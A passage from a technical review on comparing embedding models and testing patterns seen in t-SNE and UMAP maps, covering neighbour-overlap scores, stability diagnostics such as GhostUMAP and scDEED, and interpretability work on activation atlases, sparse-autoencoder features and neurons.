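Each measure has an overview with a column for every neighbourhood size or rank. Each cell in a column stands for a possible value, and its colour shows how many objects have that value. Clicking a cell selects its objects and highlights them in the other views, so the user can check, for example, whether the objects with the least overlap are also in sparse regions.

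In one example, *embComp* compares two embeddings of 1,477 visualization papers, one made from the abstracts and the other from the full texts. Only 29 papers had the same nearest neighbour in both. The papers with the most neighbours in common, 18 to 20 out of 30, were mostly about networks or graphs. "Sequential Document Visualization" had none in common. Its neighbours in the abstract embedding were about high-dimensional data, while those in the full-text embedding were about text, a closer match to its title. A few examples like this suggest that full texts capture narrower topics, but a reader could not tell from the neighbour counts alone which embedding was better.

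### Comparing shapes

Neighbour scores also don't directly show whether a whole cluster has split or merged. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) uses mapper, a method from topology, to summarise each embedding space as a graph, and then compares the graphs. The program gives each object a number, by default the length of its vector, and divides the range of these numbers into overlapping intervals. It clusters the objects within each interval and draws each cluster as a node. Because the intervals overlap, an object can belong to two clusters, and the program joins any two nodes that share an object.

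The program then links each node of one graph to the nodes of the other that contain some of the same objects. While laying out the graphs, it pulls linked nodes towards similar positions, more strongly if their Jaccard similarity is high. It also searches for matching regions and sorts them into five patterns:

- **One-to-one:** a piece of one graph corresponds to a single piece of the other.
- **Fan-out:** one piece splits into several.
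- **Fan-in:** several pieces merge into one.
- **Crossing:** several pieces exchange members with several others.
- **Vanishing or appearance:** a piece has no counterpart.

Yan and colleagues used TopoAlign to compare CLIP's embeddings of images and their captions. One crossing involved pictures of women, fire hydrants, and women with fire hydrants. The image embeddings placed the women with hydrants among the other women, but the caption embeddings placed them among the other hydrants. A neighbour score would have shown only that these pictures' neighbours had changed, and the user would have had to work out the regrouping from the neighbour lists.

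The patterns depend on the settings, so a fan-out is only a hint about where to look. When Yan and colleagues compared BERT after two and six rounds of fine-tuning, the default settings divided one piece of the earlier graph among seven matching regions. Giving more weight to links within the earlier graph merged the seven regions into one.

The comparison also depends on the number assigned to each object. Vector length doesn't work for models such as EmbeddingGemma 2, which scale every vector to length 1, because all the objects would fall into the same interval. For CLIP, Yan and colleagues instead used the distance between an image and its caption. Both graphs were long chains, but the method partly guarantees this similarity, because an image and its caption have the same number and so always fall into the same intervals.

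### Changes that the neighbour score misses

The most serious gap in the neighbour score is that it can miss a group moving as a whole. Suppose 60 jazz songs form a tight cluster that is next to blues in one model and next to classical music in the other. With $k=50$, each jazz song's neighbours may all be other jazz songs, and the same ones in both models. Every jazz song then has a perfect score of 1, although the cluster has moved. With $k=100$, each list contains the 59 other jazz songs and 41 songs from outside the cluster. If the two lists for a song have no outside songs in common, its score is $59/141\approx0.42$.

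Sivaraman and colleagues describe this problem, and Emblaze has a measure that counts shared neighbours inside and outside a selected group separately. But if the neighbour lists contain only group members, the outside count is 0 whether or not the group has moved. A tool could avoid this by searching for each member's nearest neighbours outside the group. TopoAlign can also fail to show the move, since a cluster that stays intact may appear as a one-to-one match.

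Alignment can detect when a group of neighbours moves together because it measures how far each object has moved relative to all the others. Gonen and colleagues consider it an advantage that the neighbour score does not detect this, since names often move together without any change in how people use them. They also note that when alignment detects a change in a word whose neighbours moved with it, comparing the neighbour lists will not show why. The better choice depends on whether the user wants to know about a group's position in the whole space or the relations within the group.

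Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, found that the choice of measure affects which words seem to change. Their alignment measure was the distance a word moved between periods after alignment, and their neighbour measure was the change in its similarities to its 25 nearest neighbours from either period. The alignment measure showed more change in "actually", "must" and "promise", whose uses shifted gradually, while the neighbour measure showed more in "gay", "virus" and "cell", which gained new meanings from culture or technology. In six sets of historical texts, the neighbour measure also gave nouns higher rates of change relative to verbs than the alignment measure did.

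Human ratings do not settle which method is better. Gonen and colleagues compared the neighbour method and alignment with ratings of about 20 German words in each of two collections. For differences between fields, the neighbour method had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the ratings and alignment had 0.80. For changes over time, the neighbour method had 0.59 and alignment had 0.81. With so few words, changing a few ratings could alter either result.

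The neighbour score can also exaggerate change in dense regions. If a word has 200 near-synonyms at almost the same distance, tiny differences decide which 50 are listed. Two lists drawn at random from the 200 would share 12 or 13 words and have a score of about 0.14, even though nothing important had changed. The spread in *embComp* would help by showing that the missing neighbours were still among the closest 200.

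### Choosing the number of neighbours

The choice of $k$ also affects which words score highly. In the historical English test, "les" scored highly when $k$ was small because its closest neighbours were the same few French words in both periods. Names of days and months scored highly at larger values because their wider neighbourhoods had stayed the same. The Embedding Comparator has a slider that lets users vary $k$ and see whether an object's score changes.

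Gonen and colleagues use $k=1{,}000$ because they consider long lists more stable. They cite Wendlandt and colleagues in support, although longer lists did not raise the share of common neighbours in that study. Both can hold if longer lists make individual scores vary less without raising the average. *Consistent Alignment of Word Embedding Models* (2017) supports this. Small neighbourhoods had a higher average overlap between retrained models, but the overlap varied much more. In Gonen and colleagues' tests, their list of most-changed words became clearly more repeatable than the alignment method's list once they used around 250 neighbours. But a list of 1,000 covers a broad region, so it may barely reflect a change among a word's ten closest neighbours.

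### How much difference to expect

An overlap score can only be interpreted against a baseline. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the $k$-nearest-neighbour lists of two unrelated embeddings of $n$ objects have an average overlap of $k/(n-1)$. For 50 neighbours among 10,000 objects, this is about 0.005, or a quarter of a neighbour per list. In the comparison of abstracts and full texts, about one paper would have the same nearest neighbour in both by chance, so 29 is a small number but far more than expected.

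For scores without such a simple formula, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the objects of one model so that each is paired with a random object of the other, and recompute the score many times. If $\tau$ is a value that at most 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.30 with $\tau=0.20$ becomes 0.125.

They applied this correction to the claim that more capable models increasingly represent the world in the same way, using 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. One popular measure of overall similarity correlated at 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and at 0.45 after it. Much of the apparent trend came from larger models having more dimensions and more layers to choose from. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the models became more capable, their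 representations increasingly had the same objects as neighbours, but not the same distances between them. This is a good reason to compare neighbours when two models have little else in common.

The overlap between two training runs of the same model on the same texts is a more useful baseline than chance for judging whether a particular word has changed. Such runs share far more neighbours than chance would predict, but they still disagree about many, for the reasons described earlier. Wendlandt and colleagues found that "international" kept, on average, only four of its ten neighbours after retraining, so four shared neighbours between two newspapers are no evidence that the newspapers use the word differently.

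The baseline has to come from the model in question. In one test of random variation, reported in *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (2018), word2vec models shared on average 75% of a word's five nearest neighbours, much more than in Wendlandt and colleagues' example. The baseline also differs between words, so a single average is not enough. *Word Embeddings* (2020) defines the instability of each word as the average distance between its embeddings across all possible pairs of runs, which researchers can estimate by training the model several times. A tool could apply the same idea to neighbour scores by showing each object's score between the two models beside its average score between runs of the same model, and sorting the objects by the difference.

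For the film reviews, this would mean repeating the fine-tuning with a few other seeds and checking whether "generous" becomes more negative each time. This takes much less compute than training a model from scratch. For historical texts, retraining with a new seed shows only how much the neighbours vary because of randomness in training. Splitting the books from one decade randomly into two halves and training a model on each would also show how much the neighbours depend on which books are in the collection.

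## How to test a pattern seen on the screen

Training a model several times shows how much the nearest neighbours in its embeddings vary by chance. Mapping adds more chance variation, because t-SNE and UMAP can draw the same embeddings differently each time. A cluster, a gap, a bridge between two clusters or an outlier may come from the random numbers used in one run, a setting, the choice of objects or the embedding model, and no single check covers all of these causes.

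### Measuring it in the original space

The most direct check is to leave the map and measure the pattern with the full embeddings.

| Pattern on the map | What to measure | Sign of an artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Share of its members' nearest neighbours that are also members | The share is no higher than chance |
| Gap | Neighbours of the objects along its edges | Many of them lie on the other side |
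| Bridge | Neighbours of the objects on the bridge | They all belong to one of the two clusters, or to neither |
| Outlier | Distance to its tenth-nearest neighbour | The distance is typical of the collection |

Suppose a cluster contains 100 of 10,000 songs. If 80% of its members' ten nearest neighbours in the original representation are also members, against about 1% by chance, the map has not simply pushed unrelated songs together. But a slice from the middle of a continuous range would also score well, since most of its members are far from its edges. Checking the neighbours of songs near the edges helps show whether there is a real gap. To find outliers, the user should measure the whole collection, not just the songs that look isolated, because t-SNE and UMAP can place distant objects inside clusters.

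De Bodt and colleagues advise researchers to run clustering and similar analyses on higher-dimensional data, because an analysis of a flat map includes the map's errors. Measurements on the embeddings can rule out the projection as the cause of a pattern, but not an accident of the sample or a quirk of the model, because the embeddings already contain both.

### Repeating the projection

Running the projection again with another random seed takes little effort. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran UMAP several times on a dataset of fibre tracts with the default settings. One map showed part of one class lying between pieces of another, and a second map did not. They add that nobody can generate every possible map to find the best one, and that a map without artefacts may not exist.

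Outliers can vary just as much. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) shows six UMAP maps of activations from the language model LLaMa, and in one of them distant outliers squeeze the main cluster into a small clump. The outliers depended on the number of points as well as the seed. Maps fitted to 100,000 points often had none, while maps fitted to 500,000 nearly always had extreme ones.

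Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, measured how much UMAP maps vary between runs on 31 datasets. They ran UMAP with its default settings 1,000 times on each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 times on those with fewer than 2 million, and ten times on the largest. Then they aligned each map with the first one and measured how far apart the dots remained. The variation depended heavily on the dataset, and some maps hardly changed. For a dataset of circles in three dimensions, the number of visible clusters and outliers differed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could have counted different numbers of groups.

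Nylund and colleagues align the maps from many runs and place each object at its median position, so that nobody has to pick a favourite run. They prefer the median to the average because an object that lands in one of two places should not appear halfway between them. However, taking the median of each coordinate separately can still put an object where no run placed it. For example, if three runs place it at $(0,3)$, $(3,9)$ and $(9,0)$, its median position is $(3,3)$. The median maps did about as well as single runs on most quality measures. Colours or ellipses can show how far each dot moved between runs, though Nylund and colleagues leave open which display helps people most.

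An earlier method, described by Jung, Choi and Jo in *Projection Ensemble*, keeps only the connections that all runs share. When they compared ten t-SNE maps of handwritten digits, a group that looked like one cluster on a single map turned out to contain two entangled structures.

### A stable map of noise

The same false pattern can also appear in many runs. Nylund and colleagues ran UMAP 1,000 times on random points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which has no clusters. The median map was almost identical to a single run, and both showed crowded and empty patches that the distribution does not have.

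Any random sample is slightly denser in some places than in others. Every run used the same sample, so changing the seed could not show that the patches were accidents of sampling. An analyst who repeated the projection many times would have become more confident in a false pattern.

To expose such patterns, the user has to change the data. Nylund and colleagues added random noise before each run, or mapped a random sample of the data, and again took the median. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patches with little effect on the quality scores. Stronger noise and smaller samples worsened the local scores but improved several scores for clusters and global structure. Such changes can also erase real patterns. For example, a 10% sample includes, on average, just over one song from a real group of 12.

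In *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction*, Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara (2026) change the data by sampling it, adding noise or adding outliers. After each change they make a new map and compute measures such as trustworthiness and continuity. t-SNE scored well on the unchanged data but was sensitive to some of the changes. A method that withstands noise may fail when outliers are added, so passing one test is little evidence that it will pass the others. Hasan and colleagues treat a pattern that survives the changes as better supported, but not proven.

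### Comparing with shuffled data

Another approach is to map data that have no structure and see whether a similar picture appears. A common way to make such data is to shuffle each column separately across the objects, which keeps each column's values but breaks the links between columns. If maps of the shuffled data have islands as sharp as those in the map of the real data, the sharpness is not evidence of groups.

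However, shuffling does not always remove clusters. Suppose the data have two columns and two equal clusters, at $(0,0)$ and $(10,10)$. After shuffling, about a quarter of the objects are at each of $(0,0)$, $(0,10)$, $(10,0)$ and $(10,10)$, so the data now have four clusters. With hundreds of columns, the objects are spread over too many combinations to form such clear clusters, but the result still depends on the embedding's arbitrary axes. Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the data avoids both problems. If the real map has sharper islands than the noise map, the data contain some structure that the noise lacks, though it could be a curve or uneven density rather than separate groups.

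Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, use shuffled data to judge every cell on a map of gene activity. Their program works as follows:

1. For each cell, it ranks the nearest half of all the cells in the original space, usually after PCA, and lists their distances from the cell on the map in that order.
2. It makes a second list from the nearest half of the cells on the map, in order of distance on the map.
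3. The correlation between the two lists is the cell's reliability score.
4. It shuffles each gene's values across the cells, makes a new map and computes the scores again.
5. It labels a real cell "dubious" if its score is in the range of the lowest 5% of the shuffled scores, and "trustworthy" if it is in the range of the highest 5% or above.

For example, suppose a cell has three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3 on the map. If they have the same order in the original space, both lists are 1, 2, 3 and the score is 1. If the two closest are swapped, the first list is 2, 1, 3 and the score is 0.5.

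On a published t-SNE map of 24,985 cells from the freshwater animal *Hydra*, scDEED labelled 4.77% of the cells dubious and 92.84% trustworthy. One type of neuron appeared as two islands even though gene activity in both was almost the same, and one of the islands was made up of dubious cells. Raising the perplexity from 40 to 230 reduced the share of dubious cells to 0.51% and joined the islands.

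The gene activity is good evidence for the new map because it does not depend on either layout. The percentages are weaker evidence. "Trustworthy" means only that a cell scores better than most cells with random neighbours. Xia and colleagues chose the perplexity that gave the fewest dubious cells, so the low count is not an independent test of the result. The score uses the original space only to rank neighbours, so it would not expose the impostor data of Bergam and colleagues.

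### Finding the unreliable dots

*GhostUMAP* (Jung, Fujiwara and Jo, 2024) looks for dots that UMAP has placed mostly by chance. It makes several copies of a dot, called ghosts, and lets UMAP place each one with different random choices. The dot's position is stable if the ghosts finish close to it, but if they scatter, the dot could easily have landed elsewhere.

*GhostUMAP2* (2025) calls a dot $(r,d)$-stable if ghosts that start within a distance $r$ of it finish within a distance $d$. The test covers instability caused by the starting position and by the random choice of points to push away. Jung and colleagues distinguish this instability from distortion. UMAP may put an object in the same wrong place every time, and its ghosts would then all finish close together.

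Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, instead examine what happens to a dot when its object changes slightly. They freeze all the other dots and find the best position for the free one:

$$f(x)=\arg\min_y L(y;x)$$

Here $x$ is the object's data, $y$ is its position on the map, and $L$ is the part of the loss that depends on that position. Freezing the other dots saves a lot of computation, but assumes that one object hardly affects the rest. In their tests, removing an object changed the map by about 4–7% with 1,000 points and 3–4% with 5,000. The assumption can fail badly, as when Bergam and colleagues erased two clusters by adding a single point.

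In one experiment with t-SNE, an object was moved in a straight line between the centres of two overlapping clusters. Just before the halfway point, a step of 1% of the distance made its dot on the map jump from one island to the other. The map had no place for objects in between, so ambiguous objects looked like clear members of one cluster.

The perturbation score detects such jumps. The program pushes an object a moderate distance along the main directions of the data and records how far its dot moves. If the score is high, it is doubtful that the dot belongs to its cluster.

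The singularity score measures how strongly a dot's position responds to extremely small changes. It is the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian matrix, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the dot. In one dimension, if the loss near the dot is $\tfrac12hy^2$, a small force $g$ moves the dot by $g/h$. If $h$ falls from 2 to 0.02, the same force moves it 100 times as far. High scores scattered across a map suggest that the perplexity is too low and that many small clusters are spurious.

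To test the perturbation score, the researchers mixed ordinary photographs with pictures of textures. t-SNE placed some of the textures inside clusters of deer, trucks and cars. In these three clusters, a random texture scored higher than a random photograph about 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is therefore a useful hint about where to look, but many textures would still go unnoticed.

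The exact score took 35.2 seconds per image on a laptop, so 5,000 images would take about two days. Shortcuts reduced the time to 0.47 seconds per image, or about 40 minutes for the whole set. Computing all 5,000 singularity scores took 15.9 seconds.

Diagnostics can give conflicting results. For one set of mouse brain data, the singularity score led to a perplexity of 95, DynamicViz, which repeatedly resamples the data, led to 10, and scDEED led to 10 or 145 depending on the rule. When t-SNE tore a rolled-up sheet in two, the perturbation score marked the tear, while scDEED labelled most of the points dubious. Liu and colleagues ran these comparisons and chose cases that suit their own singularity and perturbation scores, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any one diagnostic when choosing settings.

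### A lesion among normal tissue

Sivaraman and colleagues describe a case in which repeated maps drew attention to a single object. A researcher had trained a model to distinguish breast cancer lesions from normal tissue in mammograms. The researcher loaded 1,500 image patches, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers, into Emblaze and made five UMAP maps from different random starts.

A very long star trail ran between the two main clusters. It belonged to a patch that was labelled as a lesion but lay among normal tissue on all but one of the maps. After looking at the nearest dots on each map, the researcher concluded that the patch was probably mislabelled normal tissue, and that the model had embedded it correctly.

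The maps support only part of this conclusion. Four of the five suggest that the patch's embedding is close to those of normal tissue, and a neighbour list from the original space could have confirmed this. But the patch might also be a real lesion that the model mistakes for normal tissue. That error would be more dangerous and would produce the same maps. A radiologist or the patient's records might settle the question, but Sivaraman and colleagues report no such check.

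They write that the researcher would probably have missed the patch with any single map. Four of the five maps would have shown a lesion-coloured dot among normal ones, but it would have been easy to overlook among 1,500 dots without the trail, which made it conspicuous.

The researcher also found that image patches from the edge of the breast kept the same arrangement on every map, and took this as a strong sign that the model represented them similarly. Stable patches also appeared in the Gaussian noise, so a group like this needs to be checked in the original space too.

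### New objects and other models

To check whether a pattern would appear in a new sample, the user can divide the objects into two halves before making any map, look for patterns in one half, and test them on the other. The user cannot learn this from more runs or a neighbour list.

Testing a pattern requires an exact definition of it in the original space, such as the axis between the centres of two clusters. New points can then be placed on that axis. If the clusters are real and well separated, the new points will form two groups with few points between them. If the clusters came from noise, new points from the same noise will form a single group around the middle, even though the original clusters lie far apart on the axis. A difference in averages between the two sides is not enough, because splitting the points anywhere along the axis produces one.

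Held-out objects cannot reveal a fault that both halves of the collection share. If the collection contains 500 copies of one advertisement, both halves will have a tight cluster of advertisements.

Placing the new objects on the old map is a less reliable test. Standard t-SNE has no formula for new points, so some programs train a neural network to place them. In *Local Neighborhood Instability in Parametric Projections*, Dennig and Keim (2026) added small amounts of noise to selected objects and found regions where such networks moved the dots unpredictably. Standard measures of neighbourhood preservation had not revealed these regions.

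Repeating the analysis with a second embedding model tests whether a pattern is specific to the first. If the pattern disappears, either it was an artifact of the first model or the second model does not represent it. If it remains, both models may still have learned it from similar training data. Agreement also does not show that either model uses the pattern. Testing that requires an experiment on the network itself.

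Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, applied this check to a UMAP map of texts that 16 language models wrote from prompts with no stated topic. Each family of models favoured different regions of the map. A second embedding model produced a very similar map, but they also changed UMAP's number of neighbours from 5 to 8 "to improve visual comparability", so the comparison does not show how similar the maps would have been with the same setting. Their main finding does not depend on the map, because they also counted the topics. For example, 27.1% of the texts from the GPT-OSS models were about programming.

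### Trying settings until the picture looks right

Kwon and Zou disclosed their change, but many researchers try settings that readers never hear about. Suppose a misleading cluster appears by chance on 5% of maps. Someone who makes 20 independent maps has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once:

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

Maps of the same data are not independent, so the true figure will differ. But if the researcher publishes only the map with the cluster, readers cannot know that the other maps lacked it. Choosing the map that best separates known groups has a similar effect, because the map was selected for agreeing with the labels.

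Trying several settings is still useful when the user records what each one does. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaLens*, present a method for examining a single setting, $\lambda$, in a version of t-SNE that maps networks. Unlike GhostUMAP or scDEED, it does not judge individual dots. It traces how $\lambda$ changes the weights of each node's neighbours before the layout begins. If the original weights are $p_i$, the program finds the exponent $\gamma$ for which

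$$\sum_i p_i^{\gamma}=\lambda$$

and replaces each weight with $p_i^{\gamma}/\lambda$. Take a node whose neighbours have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\lambda=1$ the weights stay the same, and with $\lambda=3$ they all become a third. With $\lambda=15$, $\gamma$ is −1 and the weights become 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67, so the weakest neighbour is now the strongest. A cluster that appears only at $\lambda=15$ may therefore come from neighbourhoods that the setting has turned upside down.

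LambdaLens then makes a map for each value of $\lambda$ with the same seed and starting positions, aligns the maps, and measures how far the dots move relative to the size of the map. Across 16 values of $\lambda$, the average movement was 0.854 for Cora and 0.193 for PubMed, both networks of research papers, and 0.095 for handwritten digits. Random starting positions alone changed the maps by roughly 17–27%, so without a shared start, the effect of $\lambda$ on PubMed would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

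Trying many values of $\lambda$ may also gain little over trying a few. On four datasets with known classes, the best of four values reached 98.48–100% of the best score among 16. Each search used a single seed. The best map was chosen using the known classes, so the result offers less guidance for a collection without labels.

### What a published figure should report

De Bodt and colleagues recommend that authors report the software version and settings, the range of methods and settings they tried, and any later analysis that the map inspired. They also suggest publishing additional maps and, if the map is important to the argument, a measure such as the share of nearest neighbours it preserves. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, they would remove the axis tick marks, which imply that readers can measure distances between clusters. They would also keep both axes at the same scale, because stretching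 one distorts the distances.

The warnings need to be close to the picture. A project to sequence the genomes of a million US volunteers published a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its distinct clusters falsely implied that biology determines race. Nylund and colleagues call the sharp clusters an artefact of UMAP and say the figure did not convey this uncertainty. A list of settings in the methods section would not have corrected the impression that race is biologically determined.

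A caption can give the most important facts. For an imaginary map of songs, it might read: "This map is the first of 20 UMAP runs with 15 neighbours, min-dist 0.1 and cosine distance. The jazz cluster appears in 17 of the runs. On average, eight of the ten nearest neighbours of each song in the cluster, measured in the original space, are also jazz songs. Distances between clusters are not meaningful."

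## Maps and neighbourhoods inside neural networks

Interpretability researchers, who study how a neural network arrives at its output, use the same maps and neighbour lists. Their points are usually hidden-layer activations or directions rather than finished embeddings. Mapping activations shows which inputs have similar representations at a given layer. Directions are fixed vectors that a network can add to its activations in larger or smaller amounts, and mapping them shows which ones resemble each other.

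### Averaging a million activations

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the hidden layers of InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into classes such as "fireboat" and "snorkel". They ran a million photographs through it. Because the network computes a separate activation vector for each patch of a photograph, they kept the vector for one random patch per photograph. They then used UMAP to lay out the resulting million vectors, each with up to several hundred numbers, on a plane.

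A million dots would have been hard to read. The researchers therefore drew a grid over the map, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated an image for each average $v$. To make the image, a program adjusts the pixels step by step until they produce an activation $h$ in the right direction. It tries to maximise

$$(h\cdot v)\,\cos(h,v)^n$$

where a larger $n$ puts more weight on the direction of $h$ and less on its length. Each cell also has a label, the class whose score its activations raise most, according to a linear estimate. In the atlas of one middle layer, animal heads give way to fur, then to legs, bare ground, beaches and open water.

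The averages can be misleading. Suppose half of the activations in a cell are near $(10,0)$, which stands for fur, and half are near $(0,10)$, which stands for grass. The average is $(5,5)$, and the program will draw furry grass that may not resemble any patch in the cell. Rare activations also disappear, because ten unusual ones among a thousand make up only 1% of the average. Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features. They also tried clustering the activations with methods such as k-means, but found the resulting images harder to interpret. Showing how similar each cell's activations are to their average would at least help users spot mixed cells.

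The UMAP layout adds its own errors. Carter and colleagues traced paths across the atlas, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but they note that they drew these on the projection and do not know how the paths run through the original space.

They did test some ideas they got from the images. When they compared the activations behind "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network's answer changed to the intended class for about two in five. These were selected examples, and not every image in the atlas led to a patch that worked. But the baseball result does not depend on UMAP or the grid, so it is much better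 evidence about the network than the atlas itself.

### Maps of features

An activation usually combines many things at once, such as the topic of a text, its language and the position of a word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each of the first network's activations from a few components, called features. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $h$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, $x\approx\sum_i h_i d_i$. The vector $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the full set of vectors is the dictionary.

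*Methodological disaster zone* calls each $d_i$ a "candidate feature direction" because the method relies on the assumption that the network stores at least some of its features as directions. A feature map compares these directions, usually by cosine similarity, and not the texts on which the features are active. A feature for French and a feature for cooking may both be active on a French recipe even though their directions have a cosine similarity near zero.

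Anthropic, the company behind the language model Claude, made the best-known maps of this kind. It announced the first study in 2023 in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*. The technical paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, trained dictionaries of several sizes on a very small language model and put their feature directions on one UMAP map. A feature from a small dictionary often lay among several narrower ones from a larger dictionary. The researchers called this feature splitting. For example, a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, split into three.

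The next study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), used dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features for a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. It identified each feature's neighbours by the cosine similarity of their directions. Features for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake were near one for the Golden Gate Bridge. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two features in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

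Feature splitting makes neighbour lists depend on the size of the dictionary. A single San Francisco feature may have other cities as its ten nearest neighbours, but if a larger dictionary splits it into eleven features, the ten nearest neighbours of one may all be the other San Francisco features. This change gives no new information about the language model, which is the same in both cases.

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason for splitting. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises using many features at once. Suppose a model represents some property as a point on a circle. Two directions at right angles can describe every point (with two more for negative values), but most points would need two features at a time. The penalty favours a set of directions around the circle, with one feature for each stretch of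 it. With 12 evenly spaced directions, every point is within 15° of one, and using only the nearest leaves an error of up to 26% of the radius. With 24 directions, the error is at most 13%, and neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.97 instead of 0.87. A larger dictionary can therefore divide the same circle into smaller pieces, and the divisions need not match any boundary in the model.

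Anyone can browse such dictionaries on Neuronpedia, which hosts them for many open models, including Google's Gemma 3, several of Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The labels in feature browsers are often ones that a language model generated from some of the texts on which a feature is active. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* reports that automatic labels often missed features' role in counting characters. A search for "position in the line" could therefore miss the features that track it.

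### Individual neurons again

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too confusing to interpret, but some have recently gone back to neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron in the layers they study adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the network's running total. Researchers can therefore put neurons on a map or neighbour list, as they do with autoencoder features, but without having to train a second network or choose a dictionary size.

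The inputs that activate a neuron can look unrelated even when its output makes sense. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps the model produce the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone reading the texts that activate it would see computer security and the Bible. The neuron's automatic description does not mention John, but its output vector shows that the two cases share the name.

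Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of a Qwen model's neuron activations for each input, its loss (a measure of its prediction errors) rose by only 2.9%.

That figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Even if a single neuron is easy to describe, the full list behind one prediction is far too long to read.

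Neurons also split as networks grow. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. This differs from splitting in a dictionary because the network itself changes.

The *Neuron Persona Library* (2026) is an atlas that does not use similarity. It pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. Each dot is a neuron, each square is a layer, and the colour shows the type of reply. In about 4% of the replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Because the colours record a test of each neuron, readers don't have to guess from its neighbours what it can do. But the test used one question and often very strong pushes, so it does not show what the neuron does in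 normal use.

### Weekdays in a circle

Feature splitting suggests that a group of close features may be pieces of one larger structure. Engels and colleagues looked for such structures in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by the cosine similarity of their directions. For each group, they rebuilt the model's activations using only the features in that group, then projected the result with PCA.

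The activations of one group formed a circle of the days of the week in calendar order, and those of another did the same for the months. In GPT-2, a third group arranged the years of the twentieth century. The circles usually appeared on the second and third principal components, because the first mostly reflected how strongly the features were active. A tool that plotted only the first two components could have missed them, and the weekdays would have taken up only a tiny part of a map of all the activations.

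The list of Monday's neighbours would not have shown the circle either. As with the ring of 100 objects and the open chain, its order would be the same if the days lay on a straight line with Monday in the middle. A user would have to combine several lists to tell the circle from the line, whereas the projection shows the circle at once.

A projection can also create a false circle, so the order needs checking in the original space. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) averaged the activations for each day of the week and found the shortest closed route through the seven averages, using the full vectors. Of the 360 possible routes, the shortest followed calendar order in every case.

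#### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 questions about days of the week, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, although its representations of days and months also form circles. A clear shape on a map therefore does not mean that the model can use it to calculate with days or months.

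In Mistral and Llama, the researchers directly changed the day's position on the circle. They found the plane of the circle in the activations for the starting day, moved the point from, say, Monday to Thursday, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. If the model used only other information about the day, its answer should not have followed the change. In the early layers, the change had almost as much effect as replacing the entire activation with the one for Thursday. The plane from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well as one fitted to the questions.

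In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers, rather than by turning around the circle like the hand of a clock. To work out six months after August, the model computes $6+8=14$ and then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the number 14. Across the questions about months, it gave the expected number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never gave the name of a month.

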